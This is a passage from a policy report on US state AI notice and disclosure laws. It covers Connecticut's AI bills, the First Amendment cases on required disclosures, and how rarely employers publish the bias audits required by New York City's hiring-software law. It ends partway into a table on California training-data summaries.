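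SB 2 began as a much stronger bill. Its sponsor, Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, had tried to pass a similar bill in 2024. Senate Democrats passed it on a party-line vote, but the House never voted on it because Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened a veto.

The April 2025 committee version of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) began by defining "algorithmic discrimination". The supplement to the Future of Privacy Forum report by Gluck and colleagues lists the bill's main duties: impact assessments, AI governance programmes, disclosures to consumers, and rights to correct data and appeal decisions. Lamont's economic development commissioner, Daniel O'Keefe, opposed the bill throughout both sessions.

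On the night of 14 May, senators struck a deal that CT Mirror (2025), a non-profit news site, credited with the bipartisan vote. The deal removed the ban on algorithmic discrimination in jobs, loans, health care, college admissions and housing, according to News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*. Senator Gary Winfield voted for the bill but said it had "a glaring hole in it". Maroney told Pluribus News he was disappointed not to have built a coalition big enough to pass "the important parts of the bill". He had put a strong bipartisan vote first because it might help the bill in the House.

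Last-minute amendments weakened the bill's duties to assess AI systems and reduce discrimination in order to make it more palatable to Lamont, according to CT Mirror (2025). Lamont still feared "a patchwork quilt of regulations" in which Connecticut would be stricter than most states, Government Technology (2025) reported, and he considered the state's existing consumer protection laws strong. The House speaker, Matt Ritter, again declined to call a vote, and the bill did not become law even though Maroney had given up much of its substance.

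Yet Connecticut passed stronger duties that year. SB 1295, another Maroney bill, amended the state's privacy law to require companies to assess the impact of certain automated decisions. It also lets people question those decisions and, when the decision concerns housing, correct the data. Gluck and colleagues found that no state enacted a new free-standing law on high-risk AI in 2025, and that such duties became law only through changes to existing statutes. Moving a duty into a familiar privacy law may therefore help it pass as much as weakening it does.

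Maroney succeeded on the third attempt, with substantive rules on narrower subjects instead of the general disclosure bill he had failed to pass. After a deal between Maroney and Lamont, SB 5 of 2026 passed the Senate 32–4 and the House 131–17 (Broadband Breakfast, *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill*, 2026). It sets rules for AI chatbots and young people's social media, and creates a "sandbox" in which companies can test new technology (CT Mirror, 2026). Parents can sue over some harms to children (IBTimes UK, *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*).

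### Six explanations for settling on notice

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that disclosure attracts lawmakers because it lets them respond to a problem with little public money, and because it appeals both to people who favour free markets and to people who favour informed personal choice. Their account covers three of the usual explanations for notice laws: they cost industry little, need no agency budget, and appeal to both parties. The other three are that legislators don't know what else to require, that notices are safer in court, and that states fear the federal government.

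**Low cost to industry** helps explain why AB 2013 passed so easily. California's committee staff described the bill's requirements as "modest", and opposition fell as those requirements shrank. The groups that stayed opposed worried less about the cost of writing a summary than about what it would reveal. SIIA was still raising trade secrets and liability in August, and Chamber of Progress said that disclosure could expose business strategies. Cost can't explain why SB 2 failed, because senators had already removed its most expensive duties.

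AB 2013 needed no agency budget, unlike a related California bill, AB 3204. AB 3204 would have made organisations that train AI on the personal data of at least 1,000 people or households register with the state's privacy agency. The committee that handled AB 2013 approved AB 3204 8–0, a week before it approved AB 2013. But the agency estimated that AB 3204 would require four new staff at about $804,000 a year, according to CalMatters' *AB 3204* (2024), so the bill went to the Appropriations Committee, which held it on 16 May. Legislative staff classed AB 2013 as having no fiscal effect because it gave no agency anything to do, and it never had to pass that committee.

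This is the clearest evidence for any of the six explanations, although it is only one pair of bills. AB 3204 also carried fines of up to $5,000 a day, and SIIA's *AB 3204 (Bauer-Kahan) Data Digesters* (2024) criticized it as "overbroad, burdensome, and unnecessary". The Appropriations Committee gave no reason in its published action for stopping the bill, and $804,000 is tiny relative to California's budget. AB 2013 certainly avoided one committee that could have stopped it, but it did so by giving no agency the money or staff to enforce it.

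**Bipartisan appeal.** Maroney acted on this theory, and the Senate vote on SB 2 did become bipartisan. But notice bills don't start out with support from both parties. Gluck and colleagues found that Democrats sponsored about three-quarters of the AI bills of 2025 and tended to favour transparency and consumer protection, while Republicans leaned towards liability protections and rules for government use. Bills that go beyond notice can also win both parties' votes. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), a review by the director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, reports that six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control had enacted companion-chatbot or similar laws that year. Most of these laws go beyond notice. Protecting children seems to unite the parties at least as well as disclosure does.

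Uncertainty about what else to require may lead a legislator to draft a notice bill, but it doesn't explain why legislators cut a stronger bill back to one. This uncertainty did influence some supporters of AB 2013. Oakland Privacy argued that the law on AI training data was unsettled and that disclosure could inform later limits, and the Concept Art Association called the bill a "first stone". Connecticut's senators, however, already had a draft with impact assessments and a discrimination ban, and they removed both because the governor objected.

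**Legal safety.** The Assembly privacy committee's and Senate Judiciary Committee's analyses of AB 2013 covered two legal risks to companies, exposure of trade secrets and lawsuits from customers, but not whether the bill might violate companies' free-speech rights. Staff chose the phrase "high-level summary" to address the trade-secret risk. The AI company xAI later sued to block the law anyway, on both trade-secret and free-speech grounds, as Shen and colleagues describe. Legislators may privately have thought notices were legally safer, but these analyses contain no evidence that they did.

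Federal pressure came too late to affect AB 2013, which the governor signed in September 2024. But the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws in the same month that the Connecticut Senate voted on SB 2. MultiState's *Connecticut’s AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* (2025), a newsletter from a firm that tracks state bills, describes the cuts to SB 2 as part of a wider shift against AI regulation. But Lamont said he worried that strict rules would put Connecticut at a disadvantage in AI development, and he had made the same veto threat in 2024, a year before the proposed freeze.

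Pressure on states grew in December 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome" and to explore withholding broadband grants from states with "onerous" ones. Brennen looked for signs that states with more money at stake were holding back. By July 2026, states without a new AI law had been allotted an average of $920.9 million in broadband grants, against $742.2 million for states with one. But most of that difference came from California, which had not yet passed its AI bills for the year. If California is counted as having a new law, the average is $779.6 million for states without one and $873.7 million for states with one. The order also spared child safety and data centres, two of the areas where states were most active in 2026. If the order had an effect, it may have changed the subjects states chose more than it pushed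 them towards notices.

The governor's veto explains Connecticut's result better than any of the six explanations. In 2025, Virginia's governor similarly vetoed HB 2094, which would have required impact assessments and reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Sponsors facing a likely veto have to guess which duties the governor will accept, and Maroney, the Connecticut sponsor, guessed wrong.

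### How many AI bills become law

Counts of state AI laws vary widely because they include different things. For 2025, Brennen's centre counted 159 enacted AI laws. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Family Studies, cites MultiState's figures, in which 136 of 1,136 bills were enacted (12 per cent) and only 26 of the new laws directly regulate AI companies. The others include budgets, criminal laws and rules for government agencies. Gluck and colleagues excluded most bills of these kinds and tracked 210 bills.

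States passed AI laws a little more slowly in 2026. By 1 July they had enacted 109, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, and 29 states had enacted at least one, compared with 39. Ten of the remaining 21 states were still in session.

Gluck and colleagues put the enactment rate for their 210 bills at about 9 per cent. They give much higher rates for bills that put duties on industry: 15 per cent for those about particular uses of AI, 24 per cent for those about particular technologies, and 26 per cent for those about liability and accountability. These higher rates are inconsistent with the supplement, which lists only 20 enacted bills. In the supplement, 160 of the 210 bills put duties on industry. The published shares divide these into 67, 47 and 38 bills, with 8 left over, so the three rates would mean that about 31 bills were enacted.

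| Type of bill | Bills introduced | Published enactment rate | Listed as enacted | Signed by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular uses, such as hiring or health | 67 | 15% | 9 (13%) | 7 (10%) |
| Particular technologies, such as chatbots | 47 | 24% | 10 (21%) | 4 (9%) |
| Liability and accountability | 38 | 26% | 7 (18%) | 3 (8%) |

Double counting explains part of the gap. Five of the 20 bills have more than one label, and Utah's law on mental-health chatbots has three, so there are 26 labels in total. About five enactments remain unexplained.

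A bigger problem is that Gluck and colleagues counted bills as "enacted" once they had passed both chambers, and nine of the 20 were still waiting for a governor's signature. If only the 11 signed bills are counted, the three types had almost the same success rate, between 8 and 10 per cent. The apparent advantage of technology and liability bills came from unsigned bills in California and New York.

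The overall figure of 9 per cent is also too low for the full set. It matches the 20 industry bills divided by all 210 bills, about 50 of which put no duties on industry. A separate table of every enacted bill attributes 40.5 per cent to Republicans and 59.5 per cent to Democrats. Those percentages require at least 37 enacted bills, which would put the overall rate at 18 per cent or more.

### Whether notice bills pass more often

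None of these datasets can show whether notice bills pass more often than others. Gluck and colleagues use a "transparency" label, but none of the 20 enacted bills has it. They label Maine's chatbot law a chatbot bill and Utah's narrowed disclosure law a bill on high-risk uses. Anyone relying on the labels would conclude that every transparency bill had failed.

Judged by their content, Maine's and Utah's laws on the list are clearly notice-only, and a few more are borderline, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Most of the other notice requirements passed as parts of broader laws. Some notice bills stalled. California's SB 238, which would have required employers to report their workplace surveillance tools to the state each year, had passed only one chamber when the list appeared.

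The figures for narrower subjects have similar limits. Fábrega and colleagues examined 43 texts on labelling AI content, of which 16 per cent were enacted. They found the texts by searching for words such as "watermark" and "disclosure", so their set has no comparison group of bills that would ban AI systems or require testing. It also includes bills from Congress, which passes far fewer AI laws than the states do. Brennen counted 14 companion-chatbot laws from more than 100 bills, but most of those laws are not notice-only. The National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 1,033 AI bills in 2025 and put 3.4 per cent of them, or about 35, in its "notification" category. The Future of Privacy Forum's supplement gives that share but not what happened to the bills, and a chatbot notice bill could equally fall under "private sector use".

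A proper test would need two people to read each bill, decide separately whether it is notice-only, and compare results. Fábrega and colleagues did this with their documents and reached a high level of agreement, so the work is feasible. The researchers would also have to record the state, the sponsor's party, the subject, the penalty and any cost to an agency, because a notice bill about children in a one-party state has advantages besides being a notice bill.

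Anyone comparing how often notice bills and substantive bills pass would have to classify every version of each bill. SB 2 was a substantive bill when Maroney introduced it and mainly a disclosure bill when the Senate passed it, so its failure could count against either type. Using only the last version would favour notice bills, because legislators seldom negotiate over a bill that has little chance of passing. A bill narrowed to notice has usually already won a hearing and some support, so it would look successful even if the narrowing had made no difference. A fairer comparison would take bills that reached a first committee vote, classify them by their text on that day, and follow them to the end. It would still miss laws that legislators weaken after enactment, as happened in Colorado in 2026.

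The sample would also have to be large. If 10 per cent of other bills pass and notice bills pass twice as often, researchers would need about 200 bills of each type for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 210 bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked are too few. According to *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025, up from 86 in 2023. Two or three years of bills on that scale would probably be enough, even after excluding those that never reached a committee vote.

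## How free-speech law favours and limits required notices

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, so companies can challenge almost any American notice law under it. Courts have mostly accepted notices that state a plain fact about a product. They have blocked several laws that made companies publish judgements, and a California law whose required label would have covered a parody video.

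### The Zauderer test

Courts apply three levels of scrutiny to laws that require speech, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026). Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it rarely manages. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets intermediate scrutiny under the Central Hudson test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Some required disclosures get a much easier test, set by the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel.

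Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, ran a newspaper advertisement promising clients that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio punish him for that omission, but it struck down the state's ban on illustrations in lawyers' advertisements. It reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because consumers benefit from the information. Requiring an advertiser to state a fact gives consumers more information rather than less, so the advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding it.

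Under the Zauderer test, a required statement must be purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Many courts also accept other state interests, such as health. Most disclosure laws survive once a court decides that this test applies.

In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Supreme Court limited the Zauderer test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply Zauderer because the notice was not about the centres' own services and abortion was a controversial topic. It also rejected a rule requiring unlicensed centres to disclose that they were unlicensed. Although this was a plain fact, California had not shown that the rule solved a real problem,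 and the required wording could drown out a centre's own message. For example, a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed 29 more words in as many as 13 languages.

Lower courts have since disagreed about what counts as controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a Berkeley notice about carrying mobile phones close to the body, although scientists disputed the danger. Courts later blocked cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disputed those dangers.

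The main rulings on notices and reports since then are listed below. Most are preliminary, meaning the court decided only who was likely to win.

| Case | What the law required | Level of review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetChoice v. Bonta, Ninth Circuit, August 2024 | Reports on online risks to children | Strict | Blocked |
| X Corp. v. Bonta, Ninth Circuit, September 2024 | Reports on content moderation | Strict | Blocked |
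| Kohls v. Bonta, California federal court, October 2024 | Labels on altered election content, including parody | Strict | Mostly blocked |
| National Retail Federation v. James, New York federal court, October 2025 | A sentence beside personalised prices | Zauderer | Upheld; retailers appealed |
| xAI v. Bonta, California federal court, March 2026 | Training-data summaries | Intermediate | Still in force; xAI appealed |
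| Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez, Ninth Circuit, November 2026 | A company's own greenhouse emissions | Intermediate | Still in force |
| Same case | Emissions by suppliers and customers; climate-risk reports | Strict | Blocked |

### Chatbot labels and price notices

A notice saying "You are talking to an AI" should easily pass the Zauderer test when a business uses a chatbot to sell something. The company knows whether the statement is true, hardly anyone disputes it, and it takes up one line. The notice also prevents deception, which was the test's original purpose. Maine's law applies only where a reasonable consumer might mistake the bot for a person. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a general chatbot-notice law.

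Required notices are harder to defend for political bots. California's 2018 bot law also covers bots used to influence a vote, and political persuasion is not commercial speech, so the state could not rely on Zauderer to defend that part of the law. The Supreme Court protected anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995. California could reply that its law applies only where there is intent to deceive, not to all anonymous speech.

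New York's price notice has survived one legal challenge. The law requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm set the price using their personal data. On 8 October 2025 a federal judge held that this statement was "necessarily accurate", because the law requires it only when it is true. Retailers argued that a literally true statement can still mislead. The judge found that they had not plausibly shown that this one did, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog by law professors.

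The retailers appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Second Circuit to Strike Down Algorithm-Phobic New York Disclaimer Law* (2026) compares the required sentence to a cigarette warning. The privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief defending it. The appeal still appeared to be pending in early December. Law360's *NYC's Food Apps Data Law Goes Too Far, 2nd Circ. Says* reports that the same court rejected a New York City law making delivery apps share customer data with restaurants, which is a heavier demand than one sentence to a shopper.

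The same New York trial court was less favourable to a limit on algorithmic pricing than to the notice. On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni blocked part of a state law that stopped landlords from setting rents on the recommendations of certain software. She treated the recommendations as commercial speech and found that the limit probably failed intermediate scrutiny, though she called it a "close call" (Devlin, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, 2026). The rent law was aimed at collusion between landlords, so the two laws differ in more than form. But a legislator who wants to act on personalised prices now has one local ruling in favour of a notice and one against a restriction.

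### A label that covers a parody

Christopher Kohls makes parody videos of politicians, including one in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocks her campaign. A 2024 California law restricted deceptive election content and allowed parody only if it was labelled. The label had to stay on screen throughout, in text at least as large as any other text in the video, so it would have filled the frame of Kohls's video.

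In October 2024, the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of the law. Strict scrutiny applied because Kohls was making political jokes and not selling anything. The judge added that the label would have been unduly burdensome even under a more lenient standard. He left in place a requirement for a spoken disclosure in audio-only messages, which does not drown out the rest of the message. In August 2025, he ruled against the law in a final judgment.

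It was true and easy to check that someone had altered the video, as the label said. The law failed because the required label was too large and applied to political speech. A small caption might have solved the size problem but not the political speech problem, which also threatens laws such as Florida's that require AI labels on campaign advertisements.

### A published account of risk

Companies have won most often against laws that require them to describe dangers in terms the state has chosen. The law in X Corp. v. Bonta required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit suggested that California could make a company disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies, but held that this law went further because it made companies take positions on "intensely debated and politically fraught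 topics".

The same court blocked a requirement that online services assess and report on the risk of children seeing harmful content, even though the reports went to the state attorney general on request and not to the public. Keeping a report out of public view therefore does not remove the free-speech problem.

The closest comparison for AI risk reports is the Ninth Circuit's ruling of 9 November 2026 on two California climate laws. The court allowed California to require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It found that these facts help investors make decisions, and it accepted studies showing that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

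The court blocked a law requiring companies to report the financial risks they face from climate change because, in its view, the law forced them to answer "a speculative and contested policy question". Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their plans. The court also noted that California could use less restrictive means to cut emissions, such as regulating them directly. In this case, direct regulation was safer under free-speech law than required disclosure. That reasoning applies poorly to AI because, unlike a limit on emissions, a rule on a chatbot's output may itself restrict speech.

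The ruling probably makes SB 53, California's frontier-model law, harder to defend, though a defence could still succeed. A developer's account of how it assesses catastrophic risk contains predictions on a contested subject. But SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework about its own product and practices, which is closer to the disclosure of existing policies that the X Corp. court was ready to accept. The required reports on new models look more open to challenge where they must estimate danger than where they must record the tests a company ran.

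### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation in breach of the Fifth Amendment, and was too vague to follow. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law.

Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. He wrote that someone might want to know, before relying on a model, whether it had trained on medical or scientific data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to change what models say, and quoted a passage about biased data. Bernal replied that the passage came from the California Labor Federation, not from a legislator or the law itself.

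But the judge did not apply the more lenient Zauderer test to California's law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints his reasoning. He might have found the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court had rarely used Zauderer outside misleading advertising, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that general summaries were of little use to consumers or that the law required more than necessary.

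xAI's trade-secret claim failed for lack of detail. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that xAI called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime". According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not identified its own precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without suing, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance must expose secrets. It also notes that the law covers systems released before it passed, whose developers had no warning. That lack of warning may be xAI's better argument if it returns with specifics.

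The vague "high-level" wording gives California a good answer to the Fifth Amendment claim, but it weakens the state's free-speech defense. Intermediate scrutiny requires a law to advance its purpose directly, which is harder to show when the summaries are vague. Shen and colleagues argue that current summaries fall short of what readers need. They were calling for better disclosure, but xAI could cite their argument as evidence against the law.

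The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The climate ruling nine days earlier probably helps California, because what a company trains its models on, like what it emits, is a fact about its own operations.

### What legislators can still require

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, to tie each disclosure to a product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. A cautious drafter could follow this advice with a notice as minimal as New York's one-sentence price disclosure.

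New York could require a much more useful factual notice, such as "other customers paid between $8 and $14 for this today". That notice would reveal part of the shop's pricing strategy and cost more to produce, so retailers would have stronger arguments about burden and trade secrets. The notice "This price may be unfair to you" would address what shoppers most want to know, but it would probably fail in court because it is a judgement that the retailer disputes.

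The doctrine pushes lawmakers towards notices with little in them, but less than it might seem. The emissions figures that survived in November are detailed, awkward for the companies and useful to readers. By the same reasoning, a state could probably make an employer publish how often its screening software rejects men and women, because those numbers come from the employer's own records. Few notice-only AI laws require such figures, and the courts are not the main reason.

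### Disputes over the doctrine

Companies and civil-liberties groups both argue that courts have misread Zauderer, but in opposite directions. The National Retail Federation argues in *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026) that the trial judge should not have applied the Zauderer test to the price notice. Some judges and businesses would limit the test to laws that correct misleading advertising, because the Supreme Court has applied it only to those laws. Sokhansanj and Arnold call this a minority position.

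In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues that courts should be lenient towards laws that promote the flow of accurate information about commercial products. Two rulings support this view. The Supreme Court wrote in *NIFLA* that it was not questioning factual, uncontroversial disclosures about products, and the Ninth Circuit's 2019 phone ruling applied *Zauderer* to a law that was not about deception. The strongest objection is that a government can choose which facts companies must disclose. A state that dislikes a lawful practice can make companies announce it prominently, even if the notice is entirely accurate.

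If courts adopt the narrow reading, chatbot labels would keep the easy test because they correct a false impression. Training-data summaries and perhaps the price notice would no longer qualify for it. President Trump's December 2025 order told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws whose required disclosures violate the First Amendment, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The order cannot cancel a state law, but it may add to the pressure on these laws by giving challengers federal support.

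### The European Union

European law also protects commercial expression and the freedom to run a business, but courts weigh these rights against public aims and give legislators more discretion than American courts do. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice upheld health warnings covering 65 per cent of the front and back of cigarette packs. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco rule requiring a warning to cover 20 per cent of each advertisement for sugary drinks, partly because the city's own evidence suggested that 10 per cent would work.

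EU and US law differ most on requiring companies to report the risks of their services. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess each year how their services might harm children, elections and public debate, and publish reports on the results. The Ninth Circuit blocked a similar requirement in California. EU trade-secret law also expressly allows rules requiring companies to disclose information in the public interest.

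Even so, European legislators have also limited AI notices. The AI Act imposes a lighter duty on satire, which avoids the problem in Kohls. The training-data summary it requires should be comprehensive but not technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. California's staff reached much the same compromise, so fear of American courts cannot be the only reason that training-data summaries are vague.

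## How many companies comply

Researchers who look for the notices that AI laws require usually find few. They have studied New York City's law on hiring software most closely. Their largest check of employers under that law found that about one in twenty had published the required bias audit. It is unclear how many of the others broke the law, because it may not cover them. Most counts of AI notices have the same uncertainty.

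### What New York City requires of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, took effect on 5 July 2023. It covers automated decision tools that screen people for jobs or promotions. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets the detailed terms. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and must post a summary of the results on its careers page. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, on the careers page, in the job posting, or by email or post.

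The notice has to explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The law also sets no minimum score for a tool, so an employer could publish a bad result and keep using the tool, although discrimination law would still apply.

Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if it uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, and that output carries enough weight in the decision. The output carries enough weight only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached by other means, including by people.

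Suppose two banks rent the same program to score CVs. One gives the score 40 per cent of the weight and a test and an interview 30 per cent each, so the law covers it. The other weights all three equally, so the law doesn't cover it. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that it isn't clear how anyone outside a company would find out if its hiring manager in fact looked mainly at the score. The second bank doesn't have to file its reasoning with the city, and a rejected applicant has no formal way to challenge it.

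### 391 employers and 18 audits

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as a keen job applicant might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice.

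Of the 267 employers, 14 had published an audit, but the other 95 per cent were not necessarily breaking the law. Nobody knows how many of the employers used a covered tool, so the compliance rate can't be calculated. The share of covered employers that had published an audit could be anywhere from about 5 per cent, if all 267 used such a tool, to 100 per cent, if only those 14 did.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether a missing notice breaks the law, because the company decides whether the law covers it. They give seven reasons why a search might find no notice. The right-hand column below shows how the city's rule applies to each.

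| Why a search might find nothing | Would this break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no automated decision tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
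| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, but the audit must still be online |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the rule says "clear and conspicuous" |

The employers' answers point mostly to the third row, or perhaps the first. The researchers emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and two others sent audits that the trained students had overlooked. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not really covered. Others posted statements that they did not rely "solely" on software, but a score can trigger the law without being the only factor.

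The study has two other limits. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers also drew their sample from companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so the results are weak evidence about warehouses, shops or hospitals.

An employer with a bad audit has good reason to keep it private. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A published audit showing a large racial gap could help a plaintiff win a discrimination case worth far more. Applicants can't sue under Local Law 144 itself. They can complain to the city, as DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains, but only if they suspect that a covered tool scored them. The state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December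 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Audit firms told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. This is the most direct evidence of law-breaking, but it is second-hand and includes no company names or total.

Lawmakers could make compliance easier to measure by keeping a register. California requires data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, to register with the state, so *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) could check the websites of all 522 registered brokers for the required disclosures. A registered broker has accepted that the law applies to it, so a missing disclosure is much stronger evidence of a breach. The count would still miss brokers that never registered. Laws could also cover any tool that ranks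 applicants, regardless of how much the employer says it relies on the ranking, a remedy that Consumer Reports describes.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every Local Law 144 audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations and containing 116 separate audits. Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500 had one, although an industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track job applications. This gap does not show how many companies broke the law, because some of the software may only store and sort applications, and some of the companies may not hire in New York City.

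The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. In the sample audit in DCWP's rule, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, the group with the highest rate, and 170 of 390 Black applicants.

412 / 797 = 0.517

170 / 390 = 0.436

0.436 / 0.517 = 0.84

Black applicants therefore got through at 84 per cent of the rate for white applicants. American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 80 per cent as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 doesn't require a tool to meet it. But employers know that falling below it may attract attention.

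The sample audit leaves out 250 applicants whose sex or race the employer did not know. Gerchick and colleagues have a simple way to show how much such gaps matter. They suppose that all the missing people belong to one group, and work out that group's selection rate if the tool rejected all of them and if it selected all of them. For the Black applicants in DCWP's sample, this gives:

Lowest rate: 170 / (390 + 250) = 0.266, for an impact ratio of 0.51

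Highest rate: (170 + 250) / (390 + 250) = 0.656, for an impact ratio of 1.27

Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. But a much smaller number from one group could change the result. If 22 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the white rate stayed the same, the ratio would fall to (170 / 412) / 0.517, or just under 0.8.

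Real audits have the same problem on a larger scale. In 83 per cent of the 116 audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Where the audits gave the number missing, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, compared with 28 per cent under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others. The audits therefore can't show that these tools treat groups equally, though the missing data aren't evidence that the tools discriminate.

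Even the ratios that employers did report look better or worse depending on whether one counts ratios or audits. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits. These findings are compatible because a full audit reports up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and fourteen for the two combined. If low ratios occurred at random at the rate Wright and colleagues found, about four in ten audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from a comparison by sex alone.

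Some audits contain almost no information about the employer that posted them. The rule lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and a reader usually can't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to share some underlying results. Auditors may also use invented "test data" when real data are too scarce, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit could not reveal any bias in the real tool.

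Some of these documents probably breach the law. Employers must publish the date when they began using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date for 86 per cent of the audits. Most of the organisations had posted an audit in order to comply, so there is much less doubt than usual that the law covers them. A few might have put the date on another page, and some reports came from software vendors, which the law doesn't bind. Renewals are harder to judge, because an employer that had stopped using its tool did not need a new audit. Only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024.

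### Training-data summaries against the statute

California's training-data law, AB 2013, leaves less room for null compliance, because a company that sells a chatbot to the public can hardly deny that it has a generative AI system. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted summaries for the law. The content of these summaries is harder to assess. The table lists some of the statute's questions with the answers that Shen and colleagues quote or describe.

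| What the statute asks | What the company answers | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
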